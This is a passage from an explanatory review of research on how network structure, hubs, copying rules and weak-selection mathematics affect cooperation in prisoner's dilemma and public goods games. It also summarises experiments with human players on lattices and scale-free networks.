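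Suppose a cooperating hub has eleven neighbours, five of whom cooperate, and gives both parts equal weight. Half of its neighbourhood, counting the hub itself, defects. If the hub picks a defector, it copies that neighbour with a probability of at least 25%, however little the neighbour earned, so its chance of switching is at least about 14% per generation. A hub with 100 links and the same mix of neighbours would be hardly any safer, whereas under proportional imitation its higher income would protect it.

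The simulations are consistent with this explanation. Without conformity, cooperation survived on Barabási–Albert networks when the multiplier on the common pot was 3 and took over completely at 4. When the weights varied evenly across the population, cooperation was much lower at a multiplier of 3 and matched the level without conformity only at 5. Every run with conformity ended with all cooperators or all defectors.

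With very strong conformity, about half the runs ended in full cooperation at any multiplier from 3 to 5, and some did so even at 2 or below. One would expect roughly this result if payoffs hardly mattered, since half the players started as cooperators. On rings, by contrast, strong conformity led to full cooperation at every multiplier from 3 upwards, because isolated defectors switched to match the cooperators around them.

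Manfredi and colleagues mention two remedies from earlier work on conformity in unequal networks. One makes well-connected players less inclined to conform, and the other divides each player's payoff by their degree. Dividing by degree removes the hubs' advantage when players care only about payoffs, but it can help cooperation when some players follow the majority.

### Planning ahead and reciprocating

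Copying a richer neighbour can lower a player's payoff. At b = 1.5, a leaf that defects against a cooperating hub earns 1.5, but it earns only 1 if it copies the hub and cooperates. The hub is richer because it has many neighbours, which the leaf cannot copy. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018) raise this objection in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* and add that people in experiments tend to return cooperation instead of comparing payoffs.

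In their model, cooperators in a donation game stop playing for a while with any neighbour who exploits them, then try again. Now and then a player reviews its strategy by forecasting what it would earn over the next few rounds as a cooperator and as a defector. If it could look infinitely far ahead, it would choose cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio was above

1 + (k/c) × q/(1 − q),

where k is its degree, c is the number of its neighbours who cooperate, and q is the long-run chance per round that a permanent cooperator is exploited by a permanent defector next to it.

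If players review their strategies once every 100 rounds on average, q is about 0.1. A player with two neighbours, one of them a cooperator, then needs a ratio of about 1.2, while a hub with 50 neighbours, one of them a cooperator, needs about 6.3. Hubs are therefore the hardest players to convert to cooperation when cooperators are rare.

Dercole and colleagues simulated 1,000 players who looked two to five rounds ahead, with 1% of them cooperating at the start. When they placed the first cooperators at random, the ratio needed for cooperation to take over every time was considerably higher on scale-free networks than on random networks with mild differences in degree. It was moderately lower on scale-free networks when the first cooperators were on the hubs. A cooperating hub gives many players with few links a partner worth cooperating with, and these players often start cooperating before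 the hub stops. Starting with more cooperators weakened both effects.

They also tested ordinary copying, again starting with 1% cooperators. Cooperation disappeared even when the benefit was 5,000 times the cost, except on scale-free networks where the first cooperators were hubs. There it could spread when the benefit was more than 20 times the cost. Under both rules, hubs helped cooperation when they were the first cooperators, but not when the few initial cooperators were scattered at random.

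Dercole and colleagues let cooperators both plan ahead and refuse to play, which is a form of reciprocity. By their analysis, cooperation requires both, because players who look only one round ahead always defect, and without reciprocity defection remains the better choice however far ahead they look.

The table below compares the main rules. The studies used different games and average degrees, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

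| Rule | Outcome on scale-free networks | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Totals, proportional imitation | Cooperators dominate for b up to 2 | Szolnoki and colleagues |
| Averages, proportional imitation | Cooperators almost disappear above b = 1.4 | Wu and colleagues |
| Totals minus a fee per game | No advantage over equal degrees at a fee of 1 | Masuda |
| At most four games per round | Less cooperation than on a ring | Xie and colleagues |
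| Copying the best neighbour | Less cooperation than on a lattice in the prisoner's dilemma | Roca and colleagues |
| Best response | Same as in a well-mixed population | *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* |
| Copying from up to two links away | Cooperation falls from 89% to 29% with a tripled pot | Inaba and Akiyama |
| Payoffs and conformity combined | Everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and hubs are easier to convert | Manfredi and colleagues |
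| Planning ahead and reciprocating | Unequal degrees hinder full cooperation unless cooperators start on hubs | Dercole and colleagues |

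## What the mathematics of weak selection shows

Simulations cover only the networks and rules that researchers have tried. Under weak selection, where payoffs affect copying only slightly, researchers can prove which networks favour cooperation. Most of the proofs use the donation game and death–birth updating, in which a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place.

The calculation starts with a single cooperator at a random position among defectors, and the population eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors. If payoffs had no influence, the cooperator would take over a population of N players with probability 1/N on average. Selection favours cooperation if the probability is above 1/N.

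### Benefits and the number of neighbours

Under a rule that Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues published in 2006, selection favours cooperation if the benefit of helping divided by its cost is greater than the average number of neighbours. This is called the b/c rule, where b is the benefit, not the temptation. If players have four neighbours each, the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

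Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024) explain the rule in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* by looking at who competes for an empty place. Suppose a player with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour dies. Because strategies spread by local copying, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector does. If everyone has k neighbours and averages its payoffs, that extra neighbour adds 1/k of a benefit to the cooperator's payoff. The cooperator also bears the cost, so its payoff is higher than the defector's only if the benefit is more than k times the cost.

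The rule is exact only for very large networks on which everyone has the same degree. Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems*, cite the formula for smaller ones, where the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is

(N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With 100 players and four neighbours each, the benefit must be more than about 4.26 times the cost for selection to favour cooperation. If players are linked to half of the population or more, no benefit is large enough.

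The rule is also less accurate when degrees are unequal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, note that in Ohtsuki's own simulations, cooperators took over scale-free networks less often than the rule predicted. A later approximation replaces the average degree with the average degree of a player's neighbours, which is higher on unequal networks because hubs are neighbours of many players. In the group of seven acquaintances around Hal, the average degree is 2, but the average degree of a neighbour is about 3.4.

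Li, Zhang and colleagues derived a different approximation, in which the average degree remains the threshold but inequality weakens the effect of selection, so the chance of a takeover stays close to its value without selection whether the benefit is large or small. They also considered cooperators who divide a fixed cost and a fixed benefit among all their neighbours. The threshold then becomes the harmonic mean of the degrees, which is lower than the average when degrees are unequal. If half of the players have two links and half have six, the average is 4 but the harmonic mean is 3.

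### An exact condition for any network

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found a condition that works for every network. It depends on how long two players are expected to have different strategies.

Each player got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from another neighbour, and this chain, followed back in time, is a random walk along the links. If the chains of two players meet, both players got their strategy from the same source and must behave alike. The meeting time of two players is the average number of steps before random walks starting from them meet, when a coin toss decides which walk moves at each step. Players with a short meeting time usually have the same strategy.

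Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times of players at the two ends of random walks of one, two and three steps. Each walk starts at a player chosen with probability proportional to its degree.

When a player dies, the neighbours who compete for its place are two steps from each other. Compared with such a rival, a cooperator pays the cost for an extra time t₂, because that is how long the rival defects while it cooperates. Its own neighbours are one step away and the rival's neighbours are three steps away, so it receives help for an extra time t₃ − t₁. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio is therefore

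t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

If t₃ is no greater than t₁, selection cannot favour cooperation at any ratio.

Pam, Quin, Ray and Sue are in a row, each linked only to the people next to them. If the walkers start at Pam and Sue, the first step always moves one of them inwards, leaving them two links apart, for example at Pam and Ray. The meeting time for Pam and Sue is therefore one step longer than for Pam and Ray. Solving similar equations for every pair gives these times.

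| Pair | Meeting time in steps |
|---|---|
| Pam and Quin, or Ray and Sue | 15/7 |
| Quin and Ray | 23/7 |
| Pam and Ray, or Quin and Sue | 32/7 |
| Pam and Sue | 39/7 |

A one-step walk is equally likely to cross any of the three links, so t₁ is the average of their meeting times, 15/7, 23/7 and 15/7, which is 53/21. Two-step walks often return to their starting point, where the meeting time is zero, so t₂ is only 32/21. For three steps, t₃ is 61/21. The critical ratio, t₂/(t₃ − t₁), is therefore 32/(61 − 53) = 4, although these four people have only 1.5 neighbours on average.

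The same condition yields the b/c rule. *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives meeting times that satisfy t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ − t₁ = N/k − 2 for networks where everyone has k neighbours. The ratio t₂/(t₃ − t₁) approaches k as the network grows.

Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. Selection could favour cooperation on 71% of them, and on each of these the threshold was above the average degree. Networks with the same degrees can have different thresholds, even with only six players, so it matters which players are linked, as it did in the simulations that swapped links. The mathematics is exact only when payoffs have almost no influence, but simulations matched it well when cooperating reduced a player's reproductive rate by 2.5%.

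### One star and two

Allen and colleagues showed that selection never favours cooperation on a single star, however large the benefit.

If a leaf dies, the hub is its only neighbour and always fills the place. If the hub dies, the leaves compete. The hub was their only neighbour, so either all of them received help or none did, and the cooperators also bore the cost of helping. The hub's payoff therefore never matters, and it makes no difference whether players total or average their payoffs. One-step and three-step walks end in the same places, so the meeting times t₁ and t₃ are equal.

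Two stars joined by a link between their hubs can favour cooperation. The threshold is 2.5 if the hubs have many leaves and about 2.67 if they have ten each. The row of four people is the same arrangement with one leaf per hub.

The join matters because it lets two groups with different strategies compete. Suppose each hub has ten leaves, the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, and everyone in one star cooperates while everyone in the other defects. If the defecting hub dies, the cooperating hub, which averages 1.73, competes with defecting leaves that earn nothing. If the cooperating hub dies, its leaves, which earn 2 each, compete with a defecting hub that averages 0.27. Cooperators have the advantage in both cases. Within a mixed star, defecting leaves still do better than cooperating ones, which is why the benefit must be well above the cost.

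Allen and colleagues worked out several variations. All the figures below are for stars with many leaves.

| Network | Average degree | Critical benefit-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 2 | None |
| One star with its leaves linked in pairs | 3 | 8 |
| Two stars joined leaf to hub | 2 | 3 |
| Two stars joined leaf to leaf | 2 | 2.8 |
| Two stars joined hub to hub | 2 | 2.5 |
| Many stars with all hubs linked to one another | 2 | 1.5 |

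Joining stars at their hubs works best, but joining them at their leaves works nearly as well. A network of many stars joined at their hubs does better than any large network on which everyone has two neighbours, so a few very unequal networks beat the b/c rule. Linking the leaves of a single star in pairs adds triangles and makes cooperation possible, but only at a high b/c ratio.

These thresholds use averaged payoffs, but Allen and colleagues also give a formula for total payoffs. For two joined hubs with ten leaves each, using totals lowers the threshold from 2.67 to about 1.62, and as the number of leaves grows, the threshold approaches 1, the lowest possible value. The choice between averages and totals therefore has a large effect on the threshold even under weak selection.

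### Unequal degrees raise the threshold

Unequal degrees make cooperation harder on the random networks used in simulations, which are less orderly than joined stars. In *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of network with 100 players and an average degree of about 4. The critical ratio rose steadily from networks where everyone had the same degree, through small-world and random networks, to scale-free ones. This contradicts the claim that a greater spread of degrees favours cooperation.

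They also derived an approximation that shows where the increase comes from. When all links have equal strength, the threshold is roughly

(N − 2h)/(N/⟨k⟩ − 2h),

where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and h is the average squared degree divided by the square of the average degree. If everyone has the same degree, h is 1 and the formula is the exact one for such networks. It gives the correct answer of 4 for the row of four people and no threshold for a single star, but 3 instead of 2.5 for two large joined stars.

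Their scale-free network had an h of 2.07. By this formula, its inequality raises the threshold only from about 4.3 to 4.6. In a network of 10,000 players with the same h, the threshold would be almost exactly 4 with or without the inequality. The approximation based on neighbours' degrees predicts a much larger increase, because the average neighbour on a Barabási–Albert network has more links as the network grows. Allen and colleagues found that approximation reasonable for many small networks, though with wide variation. Neither approximation is easy to check at the size the early simulations used, because the exact condition for 10,000 players requires solving about 50 million equations.

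More recently, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed the ranking on small networks in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*. Barabási–Albert networks needed a higher ratio than small-world networks or networks with equal degrees. In their model, a player can add its neighbours' payoffs to its own success or subtract them. When only one player did this, the effect on the threshold was roughly proportional to that player's degree, so hubs had a lot of influence. A hub that added its neighbours' payoffs lowered the threshold considerably, and one that subtracted them raised it.

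Changing the strength of the links can reverse the penalty for unequal degrees. Wang and colleagues made each link's strength inversely proportional to the product of the degrees at its two ends, so links between players with few contacts were strong and links between hubs were weak. Players interacted with and copied their strong contacts more often. The threshold fell on all the unequal networks, and the most unequal ones became the best at supporting cooperation. In a well-known network of 34 karate club members, the threshold fell from 7.35 to 3.68.

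On the karate network, pairs of cooperators formed most easily between players with few links and rarely between hubs. This agrees with Allen and colleagues' finding that cooperation does best when players have strong ties to particular partners. If every player has one partner and a far stronger tie to them than to anyone else, the threshold approaches 1 on any network. These results support the view that local structure matters more than hubs, although the local structure here consists of pairs rather than triangles.

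### Sharing a common pot

In *Public goods games on any population structure*, Wang and Su (2024) derived similar conditions for public goods games. Each player averages its payoffs from the game it hosts and the games its neighbours host. The threshold here is the smallest multiplier on the pot at which selection favours cooperation.

Here even a single star can favour cooperation, if the multiplier is above 4. As before, only the leaves compete, and the hub's payoff doesn't matter. Each leaf plays two games, one with the hub alone and one with everybody, and a cooperating leaf contributes 1 to each pot. Its contribution to the large pot benefits all the leaves equally, so it gives the leaf no advantage over the others. From the game with the hub alone, the leaf gets back half of its contribution times the multiplier, which exceeds the 2 it contributed in total only if the multiplier is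 above 4. But then the leaf profits from its own contributions, so cooperating is no longer a sacrifice.

Triangles help cooperation evolve under death–birth updating. Wang and Su started with rings of 100 players, each with four neighbours, and rewired more and more of the links at random. The threshold for cooperation rose as the triangles disappeared. When players instead compared themselves with one random neighbour, clustering made little difference.

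They attribute this to the distance at which players affect and compete with each other. In these games, a player's payoff depends on players two steps away, and under death–birth updating its competitors are also two steps away. Triangles bring these two groups together.

Rewiring also creates shortcuts and makes degrees slightly unequal, so it does not perfectly isolate the effect of triangles. In a star, linking the leaves in pairs to form triangles lowers the threshold from 4 to about 3.4 under death–birth updating, but raises it to 5.25 when players compare themselves with one neighbour.

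Wang and Su grew networks of 100 players with an average degree of about 4 and varied how strongly new players preferred to link to well-connected ones. As degrees became more unequal, the threshold first fell slightly and then rose. They note that clustering may also have changed. In simulations of one network of each kind, the small-world network supported cooperation best, followed by the random network and then the scale-free one.

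### Hubs that rarely change strategy

Death–birth updating gives every player, hub or leaf, the same chance of being replaced. Meng and colleagues asked what happens if well-connected players update less often. They describe four stages by which cooperation usually takes over two joined stars.

1. A cooperator takes one of the hubs.
2. Cooperation spreads from that hub to its leaves, which form a stable group around it.
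3. The other hub starts to cooperate.
4. Cooperation spreads to the remaining leaves.

The process can fail if a cooperating hub copies a defector before its leaves have switched to cooperation. To estimate roughly how much the update rate matters, suppose each hub has ten leaves, and one hub has just copied a cooperating leaf while everyone else defects. A leaf always copies its hub when it updates, and under weak selection a hub copies one of its 11 neighbours almost at random.

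| How often the hub updates, compared with a leaf | Cooperating leaves when the hub next updates | Chance that the hub keeps cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 11 times as often | 1.75 of 10 | 16% |
| Equally often | 5.5 of 10 | 50% |
| One-eleventh as often | 9.25 of 10 | 84% |

A slow hub that defects also keeps its strategy, but the feedback described in the early account of hubs works against it. Time to convert the leaves therefore helps cooperation more than defection.

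Meng and colleagues tested this on networks of about 100 players with an average degree of 6. When everyone updated equally often, scale-free networks needed the highest ratio and lattices the lowest. When each player's update rate was inversely proportional to its degree, the order reversed, and the threshold on scale-free networks fell below the average degree. When hubs updated more often than others, scale-free networks needed an even higher ratio than they did with equal rates. Changing the rates made almost no difference on large networks where players had similar degrees.

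They also used an optimisation algorithm to search for the best update rates, starting with equal rates for everyone. On scale-free networks, it lowered the rates of the hubs and raised those of players with few links.

Slow updating cannot make selection favor cooperation on a single star. One-step and three-step walks still end in the same places, so the denominator of the condition remains zero. A hub that keeps cooperating therefore helps only if cooperation can spread from it to another group.

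Zeng and colleagues found a related limit when they let players sometimes keep their own strategy instead of copying a neighbour. On a single star, selection never favoured cooperation when only the hub could keep its strategy. Selection could favour cooperation when only the leaves had this option, and the threshold on a large star was 3 if a leaf gave its own strategy the same weight as the hub's. Players in this model also play against themselves, so a cooperating leaf gets some of its own help back, which probably contributes to the result.

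### Learning from only some neighbours

Players can also differ in how much weight they give their own past success and how many neighbours they consult, as in the model in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (Wang, 2026). On scale-free networks, the threshold fell when hubs gave more weight to their own success and consulted more neighbours than other players. On networks with equal degrees, it made no difference which players relied more on their own success.

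A hub that gives more weight to its own success changes strategy less often, like the slow hubs in the previous model. Consulting more neighbours can help cooperators for a different reason. A cooperator's direct neighbours receive its help, so it rarely does better than they do. When a player consults several neighbours, those neighbours also compete with each other, and a cooperator has a better chance against rivals it isn't helping. Large variation between players in the number of neighbours consulted helps cooperation when players give no weight to their own success, but hinders it when they give their own success a large weight.

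*Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (Zhao, Zhou and Li, 2026) used a fixed network for playing and a changing one for learning, so players could copy only the neighbours they were currently in contact with. The networks were built from records of contacts in an office, a high school and a village. In all three, the threshold was lower than when players could always learn from all their neighbours, and it fell further when fewer contacts were available at a time.

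Zhao and colleagues studied a small lattice where everyone played with eight neighbours, and the threshold for cooperation was 20.44. It stayed at exactly 20.44 when everyone learned from only six or four of these neighbours, although the b/c rule might suggest that fewer contacts would lower it. The threshold fell when some players could learn from many neighbours and others from few, even though the average stayed the same. Inequality in the learning network therefore helped cooperation, whereas in earlier models that used one network for both playing and learning, inequality usually hindered it.

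A separate learning network also avoids some of the damage that changing links can do. Cooperation fell when the playing and learning networks changed together quickly, much as it did in Antonioni and Tomassini's simulations, but even rapid changes did no harm when only the learning network changed.

### Frequent exploration

Most of these proofs assume that players change strategy only by copying. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos, 2025) studies the opposite extreme, in which players mostly switch for reasons unrelated to their neighbours. The rest of the time, players compare their total payoff with a random neighbour's under the Fermi rule. Such a population never settles on one strategy, so the question is which strategy is more common in the long run.

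When selection is weak, cooperation is more common if

(R − P)/(T − S) > (κ + 1)/(κ − 1),

where κ is halfway between the average degree and the average degree of a player's neighbours. Unequal degrees raise κ and so make the condition easier to meet. But the right-hand side is always above 1, while in their version of the prisoner's dilemma the left-hand side is always below 1.

For example, when R = 1, P = 0 and S = 1 − T, cooperation is more common in a ring of seven people if T is below 0.67. In the group around Hal, which has the same average degree, it is more common if T is below 0.73. Both thresholds fall in the harmony game (T between 0.5 and 1), which poses no dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma requires T above 1.

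Frequent exploration breaks up groups of cooperators before they can help each other much. Mittal and colleagues found that when exploration was rare, cooperation could be more common in the prisoner's dilemma on networks with sufficiently unequal degrees, under both weak and strong selection.

### Why the early simulations can also be right

The early simulations found that unequal degrees help cooperation, while most weak-selection results show that they hinder it. Both can be correct because they come from different models and answer different questions. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* already described this contrast, citing the benefits of unequal degrees under strong selection alongside the b/c rule for a single cooperator.

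The starting point matters because proportional imitation gives a lone cooperator no chance. It earns nothing in the weak prisoner's dilemma, while each of its neighbours earns at least b, so nobody copies it and it soon copies one of them. Hubs can help cooperators only once there are enough cooperators. When half the players start as cooperators, about half of the hubs do too, whereas a single random cooperator usually starts with few links. Without selection, its chance of taking over is proportional to its degree, as Li, Zhang and colleagues showed. In a population of 1,000 with an average degree of 4, that chance is 0.05% for a player with two links and 1.5% for one with 60.

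The measure of success differs too. The simulations report the share of cooperators after thousands of generations, and 80% counts as a success even if defectors never disappear. The proofs concern whether a complete takeover, which is rare, is slightly more likely than it would be by chance. A network could keep cooperation high once it is common and still make it hard for cooperation to get started. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) adds that comparing networks by threshold alone is not enough, because a network with a lower threshold does not necessarily give cooperators the better chance at every ratio above it.

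But the starting point and the measure cannot explain everything. Meng and colleagues also tested death–birth updating with equal rates under the conditions of the early simulations, starting with half cooperators and measuring their average share. Unequal networks still had fewer cooperators than networks with equal degrees. They attribute the success of cooperation in the early simulations to copying rules under which players switch strategy infrequently. That fits the earlier example of two linked hubs, in which the hubs changed strategy far more slowly than their leaves.

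Strong selection contributes to this stability. Under proportional imitation, a hub never copies a neighbour with a lower payoff. Under death–birth updating, a hub's own payoff does not protect its strategy, and weak selection makes others less likely to copy the hub. Suppose two hubs earn 10 and 1.5, and a player linked only to these two dies. If each unit of payoff adds 1% to a hub's baseline fitness, the richer hub fills the vacancy only 52% of the time.

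Payoff accounting may matter more than the strength of selection. If players average their payoffs and compare themselves with one random neighbour, weak selection cannot favour cooperation at any benefit-to-cost ratio, as Zhao and colleagues note. The rival is then one step away and its neighbours are two steps away, so the extra time for which a cooperator receives help is the difference in meeting times, t₂ − t₁. This difference is −1 on every network, so the cooperator receives less help than its rival and also pays the cost. If players total their payoffs instead, the same kind of comparison can favour cooperation on unequal networks, as Mittal and colleagues found when exploration was rare. Weak selection by itself therefore does not remove the advantage of unequal degrees.

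## Experiments with people and with language models

The hub account and the cluster accounts both assume that players copy neighbours who earn more than they do. To test whether people do this, experimenters have put volunteers on networks and paid them according to how well they did.

### 1,229 students on two networks

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest experiment covered here. In December 2011, 1,229 students aged 17 or 18 at 42 secondary schools in Aragón, Spain, played the game online at the same time. Of these, 625 played on a 25-by-25 lattice with its opposite edges joined, so that everyone had four neighbours. The other 604 played on a scale-free network with a gamma of 2.7, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

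The game was the weak prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero, which makes b about 1.43. Each student made one choice per round and used it against all neighbours, as in the simulations. The instructions referred to the choices only by colour. If a student took longer than 20 seconds, the computer chose instead, usually repeating the student's last move. Students made about 90% of the choices themselves.

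In the first part, the students kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds. In the second part, a control that lasted 59 rounds, they kept the same number of neighbours but got new ones every round. They did not know in advance how long either part would last.

On both networks, about 60% of students cooperated at first. Cooperation quickly fell to about 40% and then slowly to about 30%. Cooperation levels were nearly identical on the two networks throughout, and individual students varied in much the same way. A few cooperated in more than 70% of rounds, while a sizeable group did so in fewer than 20%.

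When neighbours changed every round, cooperation was low from the start. This is weak evidence about the effect of having fixed neighbours, because the same students had already played 51 rounds and many had become less cooperative by then. The comparison between the two networks does not have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned different students to each network.

Well-connected students did not behave noticeably differently from the rest. Among students with few neighbours, those with more may have cooperated slightly less, mainly in the control, but Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant trend overall. They caution that the network had few hubs. Its degree distribution implies, roughly, that fewer than 20 of the 604 students had ten or more neighbours. The largest hub had 16, while hubs in the simulations often have 50 or more.

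### What the students could see

After each round, students saw each neighbour's choice and an adjusted figure for that neighbour's earnings. To hide how many links the neighbour had, the software divided the neighbour's earnings by the neighbour's degree and multiplied the result by the viewer's own degree.

Suppose a hub with 16 neighbours cooperates, as do half of its neighbours, and earns 56 points. One neighbour, a student with two links, defects and earns 10 points by exploiting the hub. This student's screen shows the hub's earnings as 56/16 × 2, or 7 points. A student who wanted to copy the highest earner would therefore have no reason to copy the hub, even though it earned more than five times as much.

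The students were in effect comparing averaged payoffs. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, cooperators on scale-free networks almost disappeared under averaged payoffs when b was above 1.4. The copying models therefore do not clearly predict high cooperation in this experiment, so the low cooperation on the scale-free network is weaker evidence against the hub account than it first appears. A stronger test would show players the hubs' total earnings.

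On the lattice, the adjustment made no difference, because everyone had four neighbours. Students there could see exactly who had earned the most.

### How people choose

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also found that a student's own last move and the share of neighbours who had just cooperated predicted the student's next move. They call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. The largest difference in earnings per link that students saw in their neighbourhood did not predict their next move. The table gives the chance of cooperating in the next round, according to the straight lines the researchers fitted to the data.

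| Network and student's last move | If no neighbour cooperated | If all neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Scale-free, cooperated | 48% | 60% |
| Lattice, defected | 35% | 20% |
| Scale-free, defected | 31% | 28% |

Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if their neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had just defected did not respond this way, and on the lattice they were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had.

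This behaviour removes the basis of hub feedback, which is that neighbours copy a hub because it earns more. The hub's income has no effect, and the hub counts as only one neighbour among several. On the scale-free network, when one of a student's two neighbours is a hub that switches to cooperation, the student's chance of cooperating rises by about 6 percentage points if the student has just cooperated, and falls by about 1 point if the student has just defected.

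It also explains why the two networks gave the same result. The fitted chances of cooperating depend on the share of neighbours who cooperate, not on their number. If everyone followed these averages and every neighbourhood had the same mix of players, cooperation would settle at about 37% on the lattice and 39% on the scale-free network, close to the level the students reached after the initial quick drop. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute the slower decline that followed to students who gave up on conditional cooperation and defected almost all the time.

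Some of the same researchers had predicted that the network would make no difference. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), they used people's behaviour in earlier experiments to model a mixture of steady cooperators, steady defectors and moody conditional cooperators. In the model, cooperation reached the same level on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

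*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) interprets the data differently, fitting the students' choices with a model in which people weigh their own gain against the wish to do what others do. In this model too, people's choices depend on what their neighbours do, not only on what their neighbours earn.

### Three lattice experiments compared

Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, looked for the same behaviour in three experiments, because a single one could be unusual. They used the lattice part of the Aragón experiment, a Madrid experiment in which 169 people had eight neighbours each, and a German experiment in which 240 people, in groups of 16, had four neighbours each. The German experiment used the full prisoner's dilemma, and the other two used the weak version. Cooperation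 started between 55% and 70% and fell to between 15% and 35%.

Grujić and colleagues found little evidence that people copied their best-earning neighbour. Between 63% and 76% of people's choices matched what the highest earner in their neighbourhood, counting themselves, had just done, but many matches happen by chance when there are only two possible moves. To estimate how many, they moved each person's whole series of choices to a random place on the lattice, which left people beside neighbours they had never seen. Across 1,000 of these shuffles, the number of matches was about the same as in the real data.

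The Fermi rule was harder to dismiss because it appeared to fit the German data until Grujić and colleagues accounted for how many neighbours cooperated. The chance that someone changed strategy rose with the difference in earnings much as the rule predicts, but earnings also depend on the number of cooperating neighbours. Among people with the same number of cooperating neighbours, from zero to four, the effect of earnings disappeared.

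They then simulated both kinds of behaviour. Moody conditional cooperators, who ignored earnings, produced a curve like the one the Fermi rule predicts, but players who followed the Fermi rule did not produce the pattern of moody conditional cooperation. Grujić and colleagues conclude that moody conditional cooperation fits the data best of the rules they tested, though they do not claim to have ruled out imitation completely.

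In all three experiments, people who cooperated more earned less, so the advantage that clusters give cooperators in the simulations did not appear.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to people, and note that network structure may still matter for microbes. Grujić and colleagues accept that rules based on payoffs could suit organisms that evolve by natural selection. A bacterium that reproduces faster leaves more descendants nearby, whether or not it compares its payoff with its neighbors'.

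### When people can see who earns more

A later experiment found more signs of imitation. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) placed 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, on lattices of 16 players with four neighbours each. The game lasted 50 rounds. In five sessions, players saw their neighbours' choices and total earnings. In the other four, they saw only the choices.

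Cooperation was similar whether or not players could see their neighbours' earnings, falling from about 50% to about 30% within ten rounds. But players who could see earnings responded more strongly when a neighbour did better than they did. By the fitted coefficients, a ten-point gap raised the odds of switching strategy by about 90% when players could see earnings and by about 30% when they could not. Some effect appears even when earnings are hidden because, as in the German data, the earnings gap is related to how many neighbours cooperate.

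Grujić and Lenaerts interpret this as imitation of successful neighbours, though they add that a large gap might simply provoke an emotional reaction. They also found moody conditional cooperation in both groups, so people may use more than one rule.

This imitation did not help cooperation. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators, so players who saw the earnings had more reason to defect, and a statistical model of individual choices showed that they cooperated slightly less. The effect could be different on a network with hubs, where the highest earner a player can see may be a cooperator. Neither this experiment nor the Aragón one tested that case, because this one had no hubs and the Aragón one hid the hubs' total earnings.

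### When fixed neighbours help

Experiments so far give little support to the idea that networks promote cooperation among people, but Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, found conditions in which they do. They varied the benefit-to-cost ratio of helping and the number of neighbours. Cooperation stayed high when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, which is the condition in the b/c rule. It declined when the ratio was equal to or lower than that number, or when the researchers shuffled the players at random.

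This could explain some of the earlier failures. Grujić and Lenaerts give a formula for calculating the ratio in games that do not have a separate benefit and cost:

(T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S).

In the German experiment the ratio was 3, below the four neighbours each person had. In Madrid it was about 5.7, and each person had eight neighbours. Neither network should have supported cooperation under the rule.

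The Aragón experiment is harder to reconcile with the rule. Its payoffs also give a ratio of about 5.7, which exceeds both the four neighbours on the lattice and the average of roughly three on the scale-free network, but cooperation still fell to about 30%. Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs with a ratio of 5 to meet the condition. Based on Rand and colleagues' results, they expected 45% to 60% cooperation, but they saw 30% to 40%. They suggest that the ratio may have to exceed the number of neighbours by a wider margin.

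Their own experiment is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems, because its benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 was below the threshold of 7 that the formula for small networks gives for 16 players with four neighbours each. The Aragón experiment still counts against the rule, because the threshold for its lattice of 625 players is only about 4.04.

Reciprocity could explain why cooperation lasted on Rand and colleagues' fixed networks and declined when players were shuffled. Players who keep the same neighbours can punish a defector by defecting in later rounds, which is impossible if neighbours change every round. The more each act of helping is worth compared with its cost, the more a player stands to lose when neighbours stop helping. The result therefore does not show that cooperation spreads because people copy successful neighbours, which is what the theory assumes.

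### Clustered and random networks

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, found that the choice of network made no significant difference to how much people contributed in a public goods game. Groups of 24 people played the game with their neighbours on five networks, ranging from separate groups in which everyone was connected to everyone else to a random network with few triangles. Everyone had the same number of neighbours. People who respond to their neighbours' cooperation might be expected to do better in tightly knit groups, because cooperators there can encourage one another, but the experiment did not show this effect.

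Suri and Watts then added artificial players who either always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People lowered their contributions next to a low contributor as readily as they raised them next to a high one. Clustering can therefore reinforce generosity in one group and selfishness in another, which leaves the average much the same.

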